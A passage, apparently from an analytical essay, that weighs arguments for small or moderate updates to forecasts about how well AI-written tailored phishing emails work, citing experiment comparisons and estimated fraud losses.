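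Supporters of a moderate update would trust Braunschweig more than Harvard because both writers tailored their emails. This is a good reason, but a bias spread of 0.2 seems too small for an experiment with one human writer and outdated models. They would add that tailored phishing could rise a lot even if the forecast fell to 0.52, because the AI's emails are so cheap.

Supporters of a small update would say that well-informed forecasters were never very unsure. This is more reasonable for the claim that AI can write a convincing email, which most people accepted by 2024, than for the comparison with experts, where the published ratios still range from 0.43 to 1.24. Their stronger objection is that the fraud calculation assumed half of the gain in successful emails survives the later obstacles, a share no experiment has measured. If only a tenth survived, the extra losses would fall from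 $190 million to about $38 million, or 0.2% of all reported losses.
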